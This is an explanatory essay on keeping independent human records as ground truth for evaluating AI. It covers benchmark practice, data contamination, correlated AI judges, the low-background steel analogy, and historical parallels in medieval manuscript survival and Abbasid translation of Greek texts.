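# Preserving independent human knowledge as ground truth for evaluating AI

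## What makes a human record usable for checking AI

People check an artificial intelligence (AI) system by comparing its output with ground truth, which is whatever the evaluation treats as correct, such as an answer key, a laboratory measurement or a doctor's diagnosis. For most of the history of computing, only people could supply it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write articles, label data and grade one another's answers. An answer key that looks human may therefore contain AI output, and a model can pass a test by agreeing with related models. Preserving independent human knowledge means keeping the records that people made without such systems, and continuing to make new ones, so that people can still check AI against records it didn't help produce.

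The most common form of comparison is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union, describes how to run one in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). An evaluator first writes down what ability the test should measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. The evaluator then surveys the available benchmarks, reads their items, and drops any that are too easy or too hard to tell the models apart. Finally, the evaluator decides on the wording of the prompts, the settings and the number of attempts before testing the model.

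A program can score a multiple-choice test simply by comparing each choice with the key. An open-ended task needs a rubric listing what a good response should contain, and a second language model often applies it. The network tells evaluators to compare those automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample, so the process uses human judgement twice, in the key or rubric and in the check on the grader. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its own draft guidance in January 2026, but its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

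*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Auditors would examine model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, while at the highest they could rule out material deception, though Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait out a cooling-off period between industry and audit jobs. These rules protect the auditor's independence but don't address the reference answers, so an auditor with no stake in a company can still go wrong by using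 answers that the company's own model helped to write.

### Where the reference answers come from

*Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (Jaton, 2024) describes a ground-truth dataset as the inputs a system should process and the outputs it should produce. In supervised learning, developers use some of the human-labelled outputs to build the system and the rest to evaluate it. In self-supervised learning, which underlies most generative AI, they use such outputs only for evaluation. Somebody has to decide what the outputs are, and Jaton, who spent 30 months inside AI teams as both scholar and technician, argues that the decision reflects the team that made it.

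Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, trace the human decisions behind ground truth through four sources: direct measurement, expert interpretation, the consensus of a crowd, and synthetic data. Even measurement involves choices. One team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. When the team merged the types into 5 broader classes for the same pixels, a newly trained model reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what a mission planner needs to know before landing a rover.

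Expert labels can hide uncertainty. A widely used dataset labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous based on an Audubon Society field guide. The dataset's compiler grouped mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones and didn't record which ones they were, so nobody can now tell the two groups apart.

When a crowd labels data, the rule for combining opinions can produce an answer that only a minority gave. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski examines GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with 28 emotion categories. Five people read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers, two of which included approval. The dataset's rule kept any label with at least two votes, so approval became the ground truth although most of the readers had not chosen it. Kucharski compares this with Francis Galton's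 1907 example of a crowd guessing the weight of an ox. The guesses averaged 1,197 lb, which could be checked against the ox's actual weight of 1,198 lb. The emotion in a Reddit comment can't be measured that way. The evaluator can name one expert whose judgement counts, define the target as the result of the voting rule, or keep the whole spread of answers.

Human records can still be used to check AI despite these problems, though the problems limit what any one record can show. Högberg and colleagues use the term "situated reliability" to mean that a ground truth can be reliable for a particular use in a particular context, provided its makers say what they chose and why. Choices and even mistakes in a record become a serious problem for evaluation when nobody knows what the choices were, or when the tested system makes the same mistakes.

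### Origin, date and unshared errors

A usable record must have a known origin and date, and it must not share errors with the system under test.

Establishing a record's origin requires provenance, the documented account of who made it, when and how. The mushroom dataset shows the harm a gap in that account can cause. Högberg and colleagues cite a worse case from earlier research on medical imaging. Undocumented processing had made a public collection of MRI scans artificially easy to work with, and a model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans.

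A record's date matters because records made before AI systems could write or label cannot contain their work, while newer ones can. AI contamination is the entry of AI-generated or AI-shaped material into a record that people take to be human. For example, a birdwatcher might let a sound-recognition app name a call and then file the sighting as an ordinary observation. Anyone who later tests the app against such sightings is partly comparing it with its own output.

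Test leakage, in which test questions or answers get into a model's training data, mostly affects older material. The model then scores well on items it was trained on. *What's In My Big Data?* analysed ten text collections used to train language models and found contamination from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles, and from parts of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two suites of language tests. Evaluators often use "contamination" for both test leakage and AI contamination, which is unfortunate because the remedies differ. To guard against leakage, they can use a held-out test, which is kept from the developers of the models being tested. NIST began a programme of this kind in August 2026, running models on blind datasets in a closed environment (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). Keeping a test secret does not prevent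 AI contamination, because a chatbot may have written half of the answer key.

The same tension exists between frozen records and continuing streams. A frozen record, such as a web crawl from 2021, no longer grows. It picks up no new AI contamination if its keepers leave it alone, but it goes out of date and has had years to leak into training data. A continuing stream is material that people keep producing, such as new measurements, diagnoses or reviews. This morning's river-level readings cannot have leaked into a model that finished training last year, but AI can contaminate the stream for as long as it continues.

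Frozen records are still useful. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured current AI models against ChaosNLI, a collection from 2020 in which 100 people labelled each item. Most of the items ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Because the collection preserves all 100 labels, later researchers can see where people disagreed as well as what the majority thought.

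The third requirement is independence, meaning that the system being checked must neither cause the record's errors nor share them. This matters more than the record's accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the answer key is wrong on 10% of them. If their errors are unrelated, the model and the key agree on 74% of the questions (0.8 × 0.9 where both are right, plus 0.2 × 0.1 where both are wrong). The model looks slightly worse than it is, but an evaluator who knows the key's error rate can recover the true 80% from the 74%. If instead every error in the key falls on a question the model also gets wrong, agreement rises to 90%. The key is as accurate as before, but the model now looks better than it is, and an evaluator can't detect this from the score alone.

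An early date does not guarantee that a record is independent of the model being checked. A model trained on a 2015 encyclopaedia may have learned the encyclopaedia's mistakes, and a test built from the same encyclopaedia will mark those mistakes as correct.

### How much a second opinion is worth

Evaluators often guard against one judge's errors by asking several and averaging. How much this helps depends on how far the judges err together. Take n judges whose errors have the same variance, σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the average error is then

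σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average over m fully independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. With 20 judges and ρ = 0.5, it gives 20/10.5, or about 1.9. As the number of judges grows, the result approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ.

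| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 5 judges | 20 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

An evaluator with 20 judges at ρ = 0.5 could add a thousand more of the same kind and still have fewer than 2 effective judges. Adding instead one judge of equal skill, whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs, would bring the total to about 2.9 if the evaluator weights the opinions properly. Real panels of AI judges fall in the part of the table where extra judges add little. Kohli found that nine were worth about 2.2 effective judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, reports about 2.6 for a panel of 21.

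The formula is based on the correlation between judges' errors, not their answers, since good judges often agree simply by being right. It also assumes that every pair of judges is about equally correlated. Kohli repeated the calculation without this assumption and got 2.16 instead of 2.18. The formula applies to people too. Twenty radiologists who learned from the same textbook count as fewer than twenty independent judges, though what they share may differ from what the AI models share.

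### The comparison with old steel

Physicists had a contamination problem of their own after 1945. Steelmaking uses air or oxygen from the atmosphere, so traces of radioactive material from the first nuclear explosions ended up in new steel. As Swan writes in *Epochs of contamination*, "You can't measure radiation if your instrument is itself radioactive." Builders of sensitive detectors turned to low-background steel, which was made before the nuclear tests, and salvaged some of it from sunken warships.

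Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people were applying the phrase "low-background steel" to text. The programmer John Graham-Cumming set up lowbackgroundsteel.ai in March 2023 to catalogue sources of text, images and video from before the surge of AI-generated content, which he dates to 2022. The site drew wide notice only in June 2025, when he first blogged about it in *Low-background Steel* (Graham-Cumming, 2025). Its entries include a pre-ChatGPT copy of Wikipedia, the Arctic Code Vault (a store of open-source software on Svalbard) and Project Gutenberg's digitised books. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (Pant, 2025) extends the argument to newspaper and magazine archives, provided that publishers also keep the records needed to understand them.

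The catalogue covers a record's date and, for the most part, its origin, but it cannot make the record independent of the models being tested. Language models are commonly trained on Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, so a test drawn from either would be free of AI contamination, but much of it would already be in the training data. Low-background steel does not have this problem, because a radiation detector does not learn from its shielding.

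The comparison also fails because radioactive contamination fades over time, while errors in AI-generated text do not. Radioactive isotopes decay, and governments mostly stopped testing bombs in the open air after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. At its peak, fallout added 0.11 millisieverts a year to a natural background of 2.4; by 2008 it added 0.005. New steel is now clean enough for most instruments. Atwell writes in *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* that physicists "aren't trying to find shipwrecks", because old steel is only one of several ways to cut background radiation. A false sentence that an AI generated in 2023 will still be false in 2040, and by then other writers may have copied it into places where readers can't trace its origin.

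Nobody can add to the world's stock of steel from before 1945, but people can still count birds, read X-rays or write reviews without AI. The hard part is convincing a stranger that they did. A laboratory can measure the radioactivity of a piece of steel, but for a page of text the better evidence is an account of who wrote it, when and with what tools. That account is far easier to make on the day than to reconstruct ten years later.

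## How monastic copying saved some texts and lost others

Even a record with a well-documented origin has to survive to be useful. Before printing with movable type spread through Europe from about 1450, a text survived only as long as people kept copying it by hand, and for much of the Middle Ages monks did most of the copying. Most of the books they made are lost, but enough remain for scholars to estimate how much is missing and work out how the surviving copies descend from one another.

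### From one book to the next

Monks working in a scriptorium, the writing room of a monastery, first needed an exemplar, a book to copy from. If the monastery didn't own one, the abbot had to borrow it. Lupus, who ran the abbey of Ferrières, south of Paris, in the mid-ninth century, asked Charlemagne's biographer Einhard to lend him works by Cicero because his own copy was full of mistakes. Lending was risky, and Lupus once refused to send a book to the archbishop of Reims because it was too big to hide from robbers on the road.

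Someone then had to decide that the text was worth the materials and the labour. The parchment for a large Bible could take hundreds of animal skins. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, collect estimates of how fast scribes worked. Professionals averaged about 2.8 leaves a day, so a 200-leaf book took 72 days. In a sample of 18 manuscripts from fifteenth-century Dutch monasteries, the average was 0.84 leaves a day, or about eight months for the same book.

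The scribe or a colleague then compared the copy with the book it was copied from and corrected the mistakes they noticed. The monastery could then lend the new book to other monasteries, which might copy it in turn. If nobody asked for it, the text stayed in one place, where damp or fire could destroy it.

The Roman statesman Cassiodorus founded the monastery of Vivarium in southern Italy in the mid-sixth century and made copying part of its purpose. His guide for its monks, the *Institutions*, explains how to correct a text without spoiling it, and says that Satan receives a wound for every word of the Lord that a scribe copies. The library broke up after his death and scholars have traced only a handful of its books, so his example probably influenced later copying more than the books did.

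Two centuries later Charlemagne, king of the Franks, supported copying. In his *General Admonition* of 789, he complained that people who wanted to pray well were praying badly because of uncorrected books, and he reserved the copying of the Gospels, the psalter and the mass book for grown men. Scribes at abbeys such as Corbie and Tours wrote in Caroline minuscule, a clear, rounded script that readers across the empire could read. They mainly copied Bibles, service books and the Church Fathers. They also copied pagan authors whose Latin they admired, and the oldest substantial copies of many of those authors' works date from this period. The text of Lucretius's poem *On the Nature of Things*, for instance, comes mainly from two ninth-century manuscripts, both now in Leiden.

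### What nobody chose to copy

Charlemagne's reformers wanted correct prayers and good Latin, not a fair sample of ancient writing. A text that helped with neither prayer nor Latin was unlikely to get the eight months of a monk's time needed to copy it.

Changes of format made the loss of texts worse. When readers moved from rolls to bound books, or from one script to another, copyists had to transcribe each old text or leave it in a form that fewer people used. In *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts*, Camps and Randon-Furling (2022) list such changes, along with the fall of the Roman Empire, as possible mass extinctions of texts.

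Parchment was also valuable enough to reuse. A scribe could wash or scrape off the ink and write something else on top, which produced a palimpsest and sometimes preserved the older text by accident. In the early Middle Ages someone did this to a copy of Cicero's *On the Republic* to make room for Augustine's commentary on the Psalms. Angelo Mai, the Vatican's librarian, found the older writing in 1819, and it is still the main source for the dialogue. A Greek prayer book finished in 1229 contains the only known copy of Archimedes' *Method* under the prayers.

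Other parchment ended up outside libraries. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) describes pages that people turned into small boxes, tailors' measures and packing for meat. One fragment of a Norse story collection stiffened a bishop's mitre. Bookbinders used strips of old manuscripts to strengthen spines, and many works survive only in those strips.

Historians can measure some of the losses by checking which books in a medieval library catalogue still exist. As Camps and colleagues report, the historian Eltjo Buringh used this method to estimate an average loss of about 25% a century in Latin Europe. At that steady rate, about 6% of books would last a thousand years. The rate depended heavily on who owned the books:

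- In France, where many religious houses kept their libraries until the Revolution and the state then took them over, 72% of the catalogued books have disappeared.
- In England, where Henry VIII closed the monasteries and scattered their books, the figure is 91%.
- The French royal library at the Louvre lost 92%.
- Of the few aristocratic libraries in Buringh's data, nothing remains.

These figures probably understate the overall loss. Most catalogues come from church institutions, which took better care of books than most owners did, and cataloguers often left out cheap books. Scholars can check this against early printed books, because they sometimes know how many copies the printer made. In one Italian survey, 73% of the copies of a church law book on parchment have disappeared, compared with 99.3% of the copies of popular chivalric tales.

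An old record can therefore have a known origin and an early date and still be unrepresentative. Someone who built a test of medieval reading habits from surviving books would find far more theology and far less entertainment than people read, and would mark an AI system wrong for giving the true proportions.

### Copies as a population

Scholars have borrowed a model from population biology to study how chance affected the survival of texts. In the model, each copy of a text is copied at an average rate λ and lost at an average rate μ, independently of the other copies. If μ is at least as large as λ, the text will eventually die out. If λ is larger, the text may still die out through bad luck early on.

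Let q be the probability that a text with one copy eventually dies out, and consider what happens to that copy first. With probability μ/(λ + μ) it perishes before anyone copies it, and the text is gone. Otherwise there are now two copies, and the text dies out only if both of their lines do, which has probability q². So

q = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = μ/λ, and the second applies when λ is greater than μ. A text that starts with k independent copies dies out only if all k lines do, so its probability of extinction is (μ/λ)^k.

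For example, if scribes copy each surviving manuscript an average of three times a century and the loss rate per manuscript is two a century, a text with a single copy has a 2/3 chance of eventually dying out. With five copies, the chance falls to (2/3)^5, or about 13%.

| Copies at the start | λ/μ = 1.2 | λ/μ = 1.5 | λ/μ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 67% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 44% | 19% |
| 5 | 40% | 13% | 1.6% |
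| 10 | 16% | 1.7% | 0.02% |

The copies have to be independent for this to work, as judges must be when an evaluator averages their opinions. Suppose all five copies in the example start out in one library, and there is a 10% chance that a fire destroys it before anyone borrows a book. The risk of extinction rises from 13% to about 22%, and adding more copies to the same building cannot bring it below 10%.

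In the published version of *On the transmission of texts*, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2026) fitted this kind of model to about 2,000 manuscripts of French stories about Charlemagne, King Arthur and other heroes. They simulated 250 years in which scribes copied the stories while some manuscripts were lost, then 250 years of losses alone, after the stories had gone out of fashion. They looked for the rates of copying and loss that best reproduced features of the surviving manuscripts, such as the number of copies per work and the spread of their dates. They did this three times, once with constant rates, once with each work's popularity declining steadily, and once with a sudden crisis that destroyed half the manuscripts.

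The best-fitting ratio of copying to loss was between 2.3 and 2.6. Between 42% and 66% of the works survived, depending on the scenario, but only 1.4% to 4.4% of the manuscripts did. With constant rates, 58% of the works disappeared, more than the 43% in the table, because losses continued for 250 years after copying stopped.

Works whose popularity declined survived best. In that scenario, scribes made most of the copies early, which got the text through what Camps and colleagues call the "danger zone", when only a few copies exist. They suggest that medieval authors such as Hildegard of Bingen and Christine de Pizan improved their works' odds of survival in the same way, by overseeing the copying.

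The model is deliberately crude and treats all works alike, but a few real works survive in far more copies than it predicts. Godreau, Moins and colleagues also note in *Why Do Older Books Survive (Sometimes)?* that the basic process fails to reproduce some typical features of real manuscript traditions. The exact survival rates are therefore less reliable than the finding that chance alone can wipe out a large share of works even when copies are made faster than they are lost.

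### Counting works that nobody has seen

Ecologists surveying a forest never see every species, but they can estimate how many they missed from the number they saw only once or twice. By the same reasoning, if many works survive in a single copy, many others have probably been lost.

The best-known formula, Chao1, takes its name from the statistician Anne Chao. Let f1 be the number of works that survive in exactly one copy and f2 the number that survive in exactly two. The estimated number of lost works is

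f1² / (2 × f2)

To see why, we can imagine N works that each left m surviving copies on average, with chance deciding the actual number. Under the standard (Poisson) model, N × e^(−m) works will have no surviving copy, N × m × e^(−m) will have one, and N × (m²/2) × e^(−m) will have two. Squaring the number with one copy and dividing by twice the number with two gives N × e^(−m), the number with none. Some works were much more popular than others, which makes the true number of lost works higher than the formula gives, so Chao1 is a minimum.

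If 100 works survive, 40 of them in one copy and 20 in two, the formula gives at least 40²/(2 × 20) = 40 lost works. So there were originally at least 140 works, and at most 71% of them survive.

Kestemont, Chao and colleagues applied the method to medieval heroic and chivalric stories in six languages. They counted 3,648 surviving manuscripts of 799 works, including fragments and counting each manuscript once for every work it contained. They estimated that there had once been about 1,170 works in about 40,600 manuscripts. By these estimates, about 68% of the works survive but only 9% of the manuscripts. The 9% is close to the 7% that book historians had worked out from library catalogues.

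| Language | Surviving works | In one copy | In two copies | Works surviving | Manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 39% | 4.9% |
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 49% | 7.5% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 54% | 5.4% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 77% | 16.9% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 79% | 14.5% |
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 81% | 19.2% |

The English figure is uncertain, with a range of 23% to 57%. It rises to 52% if the count includes French-language stories written in England, but Kestemont and colleagues could not explain why works in English survived at such a low rate.

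They attribute part of the difference between languages to evenness, meaning how equally the manuscripts were spread over the works. For example, suppose two collections each have 100 manuscripts of 10 works, and each loses 90% of its manuscripts at random. If every work had 10 copies, each has about a 65% chance of keeping at least one, so six or seven works survive on average. If one work had 91 copies and the other nine had one each, the popular work is almost certain to survive but each of the others has only a 10% chance, so about two works survive on average.

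French literature resembled the second collection more than Irish literature did. Over three times as many French manuscripts survive as Irish ones, but a smaller share of French works survives. But evenness can't fully explain this difference, because Irish manuscripts also survived at more than three times the French rate.

Chao1 makes no assumption about how popular the works were, but it does assume that each surviving manuscript is an independent draw from those that once existed and that scholars can tell which work it contains. Neither assumption is quite true, since works bound in one volume survive or perish together, and scholars may mistake two fragments of the same work for different works. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2026) make the second point in *Saved in translation?*, noting that such mistakes inflate the number of works known from a single copy and so the estimate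 of what is lost.

A more serious objection is that the method ignores the fact that older manuscripts have had longer to perish. Camps and colleagues tested Chao1 on their simulated works, where they knew the true losses. It estimated survival at 87% to 90% when the true rate was 42% to 66%. They think it performs better on real books, because the number of copies per work follows a different pattern there. Its estimate of 54% for French falls within their own range. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods draw on much the same surviving manuscripts.

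These estimates also count as lost those works that still exist but that nobody has recognised. In July 2026, Medievalists.net reported in *Lost Carolingian Text Written for Charlemagne Discovered* that scholars had identified a work on biblical interpretation and Islam, written for Charlemagne more than 1,200 years earlier.

Translation gave some stories a second line of copies. Kestemont and colleagues found 38 chivalric stories that survive in both French and Dutch or that other evidence links to both, and estimated that the two literatures originally shared at least 57. Most of the remaining stories survive only in French. The estimates gave less evidence of stories lost in both languages.

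### When many copies count as one witness

Scribes changed what they copied, usually by accident, so the surviving copies of a work rarely agree word for word. An editor who wants to recover the original treats each copy as a witness, meaning evidence of what the original said, and tries to work out how the witnesses are related. Shared mistakes are more useful for this than shared correct wording, because two scribes can both copy correctly from different books but are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. The editor uses these mistakes to draw a family tree of the manuscripts, called a stemma.

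Suppose a work survives in five manuscripts. A and B contain a certain line, while C, D and E omit it. C, D and E also share a dozen peculiar mistakes, so they evidently descend from one lost copy whose scribe skipped the line, and they count as a single witness on this point. If A and B descend from the original separately, there are two independent witnesses for the line and one against, although a majority vote of the five manuscripts would drop it.

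Now suppose that E repeats every mistake in D and adds some of its own, which suggests that E's scribe copied D. If so, any differences from D are the scribe's slips or guesses, and E adds no evidence about the original. Editors set such copies aside unless D has since lost some pages or E's scribe also consulted another manuscript. For example, dozens of fifteenth-century Italian copies of Lucretius survive, but most editors now trace them all to one of the two manuscripts in Leiden. The Italian copies contain some clever corrections, but these are guesses by later readers.

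Independent copies are very valuable because comparing them can reveal errors. Suppose three scribes each copied the original directly and each got 5% of the words wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, two or more of them will be wrong about the same word only 0.7% of the time, and even then they would outvote the third only if they made the same mistake. If all three instead copied the same faulty book, they would share its errors, as a panel of similar AI judges would share theirs. Scholars in ninth-century Baghdad, who compared several Greek manuscripts before translating, also faced the problem of shared errors.

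Editors seldom have three clean branches to compare. In 1928 the French scholar Joseph Bédier noticed that the manuscripts fell into just two branches in 95.5% of the trees he examined, which leaves no majority when the branches disagree. He suspected the editors' method was at fault. In a newer set of 117 trees the figure is 77%, and the simulations by Camps and colleagues, which exclude editorial mistakes, produce 57% to 67%. Random loss therefore seems to explain most of the pattern.

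In the simulations, the most recent common ancestor of the surviving copies was typically one or two copyings away from the author's original. Its mistakes appear in every surviving copy, so the copies can all agree and still be wrong, which limits what editors can recover. Editors also usually can't compare a manuscript with the one it was copied from. In the family trees of real manuscripts, only about 2% of the links Camps and colleagues counted join two manuscripts that both survive.

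### An analogy with AI output

An evaluator can try to work out what a web page was copied from, as an editor does with a manuscript. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty, and sixty websites repeat the mistake because their writers asked the same chatbot. Like manuscripts copied from one source, the sixty pages count as a single witness, and that witness is the chatbot the evaluator wants to check. An answer key based on what most websites say would contain the chatbot's error, which a single archived copy of the treaty would correct. As with manuscripts, odd shared mistakes can reveal a common source, as when several sites cite the same non-existent book. By the birth-death formula, an error that has already reached sixty sites is unlikely to die out by chance.

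The analogy between scribes and language models is loose, though. A scribe normally worked from one book, so an editor can draw a family tree of the copies. A language model draws on an enormous number of texts and usually rephrases them, which removes the peculiar wording that editors use to trace copying. A model can also produce something new, such as a mathematical proof. If a computer verifies every step, the proof is valid regardless of who or what wrote it.

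Copying also takes much less work than it once did. A monastery that spent eight months copying a book must have wanted it, so the number of surviving copies is rough evidence of what people valued. A program can produce ten thousand versions of a paragraph in an afternoon, so the number of versions doesn't indicate how many people read the claim or thought it was true.

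## How translation carried texts between languages

A text that scribes had preserved was still useless to people who couldn't read its language. Translation let them read it and also created copies in another society, where different people decided what to keep. In Baghdad, which the Abbasid caliphs founded in 762 as the capital of an Islamic empire, scholars began the largest translation effort before printing. By the end of the tenth century, scholars there had translated into Arabic almost every Greek book they could find on philosophy, medicine, mathematics and astronomy, as well as books on astrology, alchemy and falconry.

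### Who paid for the translations

Gutas (1998), in *Greek Thought, Arabic Culture*, argues that patrons in Baghdad paid for translations of Greek books because they had a use for them. In about 782, for example, the caliph al-Mahdi commissioned a translation of Aristotle's *Topics*, a handbook of debating technique, at a time when Muslims were arguing about religion with Christians and others. Astrologers wanted Greek astronomy, and engineers and officials wanted mathematics. The patrons included princes, generals, civil servants, merchants and scientists from every religious group in the city. Historians used to credit either a few open-minded caliphs or a few public-spirited Christians who knew Greek, but Gutas argues that neither can explain a movement that lasted more than two centuries.

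Practical use doesn't fully explain why patrons funded translations. According to Genealogies of Knowledge's *Arabic translators did far more than just preserve Greek philosophy* (2016), they also paid handsomely for Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, which had no obvious application. Gutas gives a partly political explanation. The early Abbasids relied on Persian officials and adopted a Persian imperial idea that translating Greek books recovered the lost learning of ancient Persia. The translated books also brought their patrons prestige.

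His best evidence for demand is that no similar movement began in the Persian city of Gundeshapur, even though Christian doctors there were already prominent in medicine before the caliphs invited them to Baghdad. Patrons also accepted the early translations even though the Arabic was often clumsy, which again points to demand. By about 1000, Arabic scientists had gone beyond most of the Greek books that interested them, so patrons commissioned new works instead and the translating stopped.

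Translation could pay extremely well. The Banu Musa, three wealthy brothers who were mathematicians and engineers, paid 500 dinars a month, a little over two kilograms of gold, for full-time translation. Such pay gave translators a reason to improve their Greek, and it made patrons careful. One patron asked for a translation of a commentary by Galen, the second-century Greek physician, then stopped the work after the first part so that he could read it before paying for more. Copies also became easier to make, because Chinese prisoners of war had brought paper-making to the Islamic world in 751.

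Most of the translators whose working arrangements historians know about were private professionals with patrons scattered across Baghdad, so translation didn't depend on one institution's budget. Popular histories often place it in the House of Wisdom, which they describe as a translation academy. Gutas thinks the House was a palace library whose name came from the Persian term for one. The few early reports of translation there concern Persian books, and Hunayn ibn Ishaq, the most famous translator from Greek, never mentions it. But the encyclopedia entry *Greek into Arabic* cites a tenth-century report that the library's director supervised a revised translation of the *Almagest*, Ptolemy's work on astronomy, so it is hard to say the library had nothing to do with Greek science.

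### How Hunayn worked

Hunayn (808–873) was a Christian physician from southern Iraq. In a long letter to a patron, he listed Galen's works and recorded who had translated each, for whom, and often what he thought of the translation. Leonardo's *Review of Hunayn ibn Ishaq on His Galen Translations* quotes a typical entry, on a short book about the stages of diseases. An earlier scholar, Job, had translated the book. Hunayn owned a Greek copy but at first had no time to work on it. He later translated it into Syriac, and his colleague Isa translated it into Arabic.

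Translators first had to find a manuscript. Hunayn searched northern Mesopotamia, Syria, Palestine and Egypt for Galen's *On Demonstration*, a treatise on scientific proof, and found about half of it, out of order, in Damascus. Later writers describe caliphs sending missions to the Byzantine Empire for books, but Gutas considers these stories too vague to be useful and notes that Hunayn doesn't mention finding a manuscript in any Byzantine city.

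Next, Hunayn compared copies of the Greek text. As a young man he had translated Galen's *On the Sects*, an introduction to the rival schools of medicine, from a single very faulty Greek manuscript. According to the biography *Hunayn Ibn Ishaq Al-'Ibadi, Abu Zayd* (2008), when Hunayn was in his forties, his pupil Hubaysh asked him to correct the translation. By then he had collected several Greek manuscripts, which he compared to produce one sound Greek text. He then corrected his old translation against it. He wrote that this was his usual practice. Establishing the Greek text first mattered because a translator who began with one bad copy would turn its errors into fluent prose, and a reader without Greek would have no reason to suspect them.

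Hunayn usually translated into Syriac before Arabic. Syriac is a form of Aramaic in which many Christians of the region worshipped and studied. Unlike Greek, it is related to Arabic, and Syriac scholars had been translating Greek medicine and logic since the sixth century. The entry *Ḥunayn b. Isḥāq* in GEDSH, a reference work on Syriac culture, describes the sequence for some of the books. Hunayn translated the Greek into Syriac, a student translated the Syriac into Arabic, and Hunayn then corrected the Arabic against the Greek, which could catch mistakes from both earlier steps.

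Hunayn also kept track of his revisions. He first translated Galen's *On the Natural Faculties* at seventeen, then corrected the translation twice because of gaps in the Greek manuscripts. According to *Hunayn the Translator*, he warned readers that three Syriac versions were in circulation, all of them his.

Hunayn's letter has limits as evidence because he was describing his own work, enjoyed criticising his rivals, and wrote after losing his library. Most of his Syriac translations have disappeared, so scholars can rarely inspect the step between Greek and Arabic. But they can compare many of the Arabic versions with surviving Greek manuscripts.

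Other Baghdad scholars documented their copies just as carefully. A manuscript of Aristotle's logical works, now in Paris, descends from a copy handwritten by the philosopher Ibn Suwar. For some of the works, he used a copy by his teacher, Yahya ibn Adi. Yahya had checked two of these works against the translator's own manuscript. The margins of the Paris manuscript contain notes on earlier Syriac translations. A reader can therefore trace parts of the text back through named people for about a century and see where they disagreed about the wording.

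### What survived, and what nobody translated

Around 200 BC, Apollonius of Perga wrote the *Conics*, eight books on the curves produced by slicing a cone. They were so difficult that few people studied them, and only the first four survive in Greek. Books V to VII survive in Arabic because the Banu Musa brothers wanted them. *The Text of the Conics* explains that the poor state of their manuscripts delayed the brothers until one of them, Ahmad, found a copy in Syria of a sixth-century edition of the first four books. Hilal al-Himsi translated those four, and Thabit ibn Qurra translated the next three from another manuscript. Book VIII had already disappeared, so the astronomer Edmond Halley could only guess at its contents when he published a Latin version in 1710.

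Translation meant that Books V to VII could survive through readers in either Baghdad or the Greek-speaking world. The survival model for manuscripts describes this advantage of separate lines of copies, but a text gains it only if someone translates it before the original disappears. Another work by Apollonius, *Cutting off of a Ratio*, also survives only in Arabic, and Pearse's *The Transmission of the Works of Apollonius of Perge* lists a manuscript of it from 1228.

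Interest in Greek texts in Baghdad may also have helped preserve the Greek originals. Gutas notes that Byzantine scribes resumed copying secular books around 800, after a gap of about 150 years, and that almost all the earliest surviving copies are of works on science and philosophy. He suggests that news of the work in Baghdad influenced the scribes. One astrologer certainly brought techniques from Baghdad to Constantinople in the 790s, but matching dates and subjects don't prove that Arabic demand caused the revival.

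The translators largely ignored Greek literature and history. Someone who had only the Arabic translations could have studied Galen's views on the pulse in detail without reading Sophocles or Thucydides. Hunayn once left a quotation from the comic playwright Aristophanes out of one of Galen's medical books because his manuscript was full of errors, he didn't know Aristophanes' language well, and he thought the lines added nothing to Galen's point. He recorded the omission and his reasons, so later readers know that something is missing and can look for it.

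### Changes that readers couldn't see

Hunayn's circle made many smaller changes without noting them. *Bringing out the text's meaning*, a study of their medical translations, describes how they used two Arabic words for one Greek word, sometimes because they were unsure of the meaning but more often for style. Where the Greek has "he explained", the Arabic may have "Hippocrates explained". This helps the reader if the translator identified the right person, but otherwise it adds a false statement that looks like part of the original.

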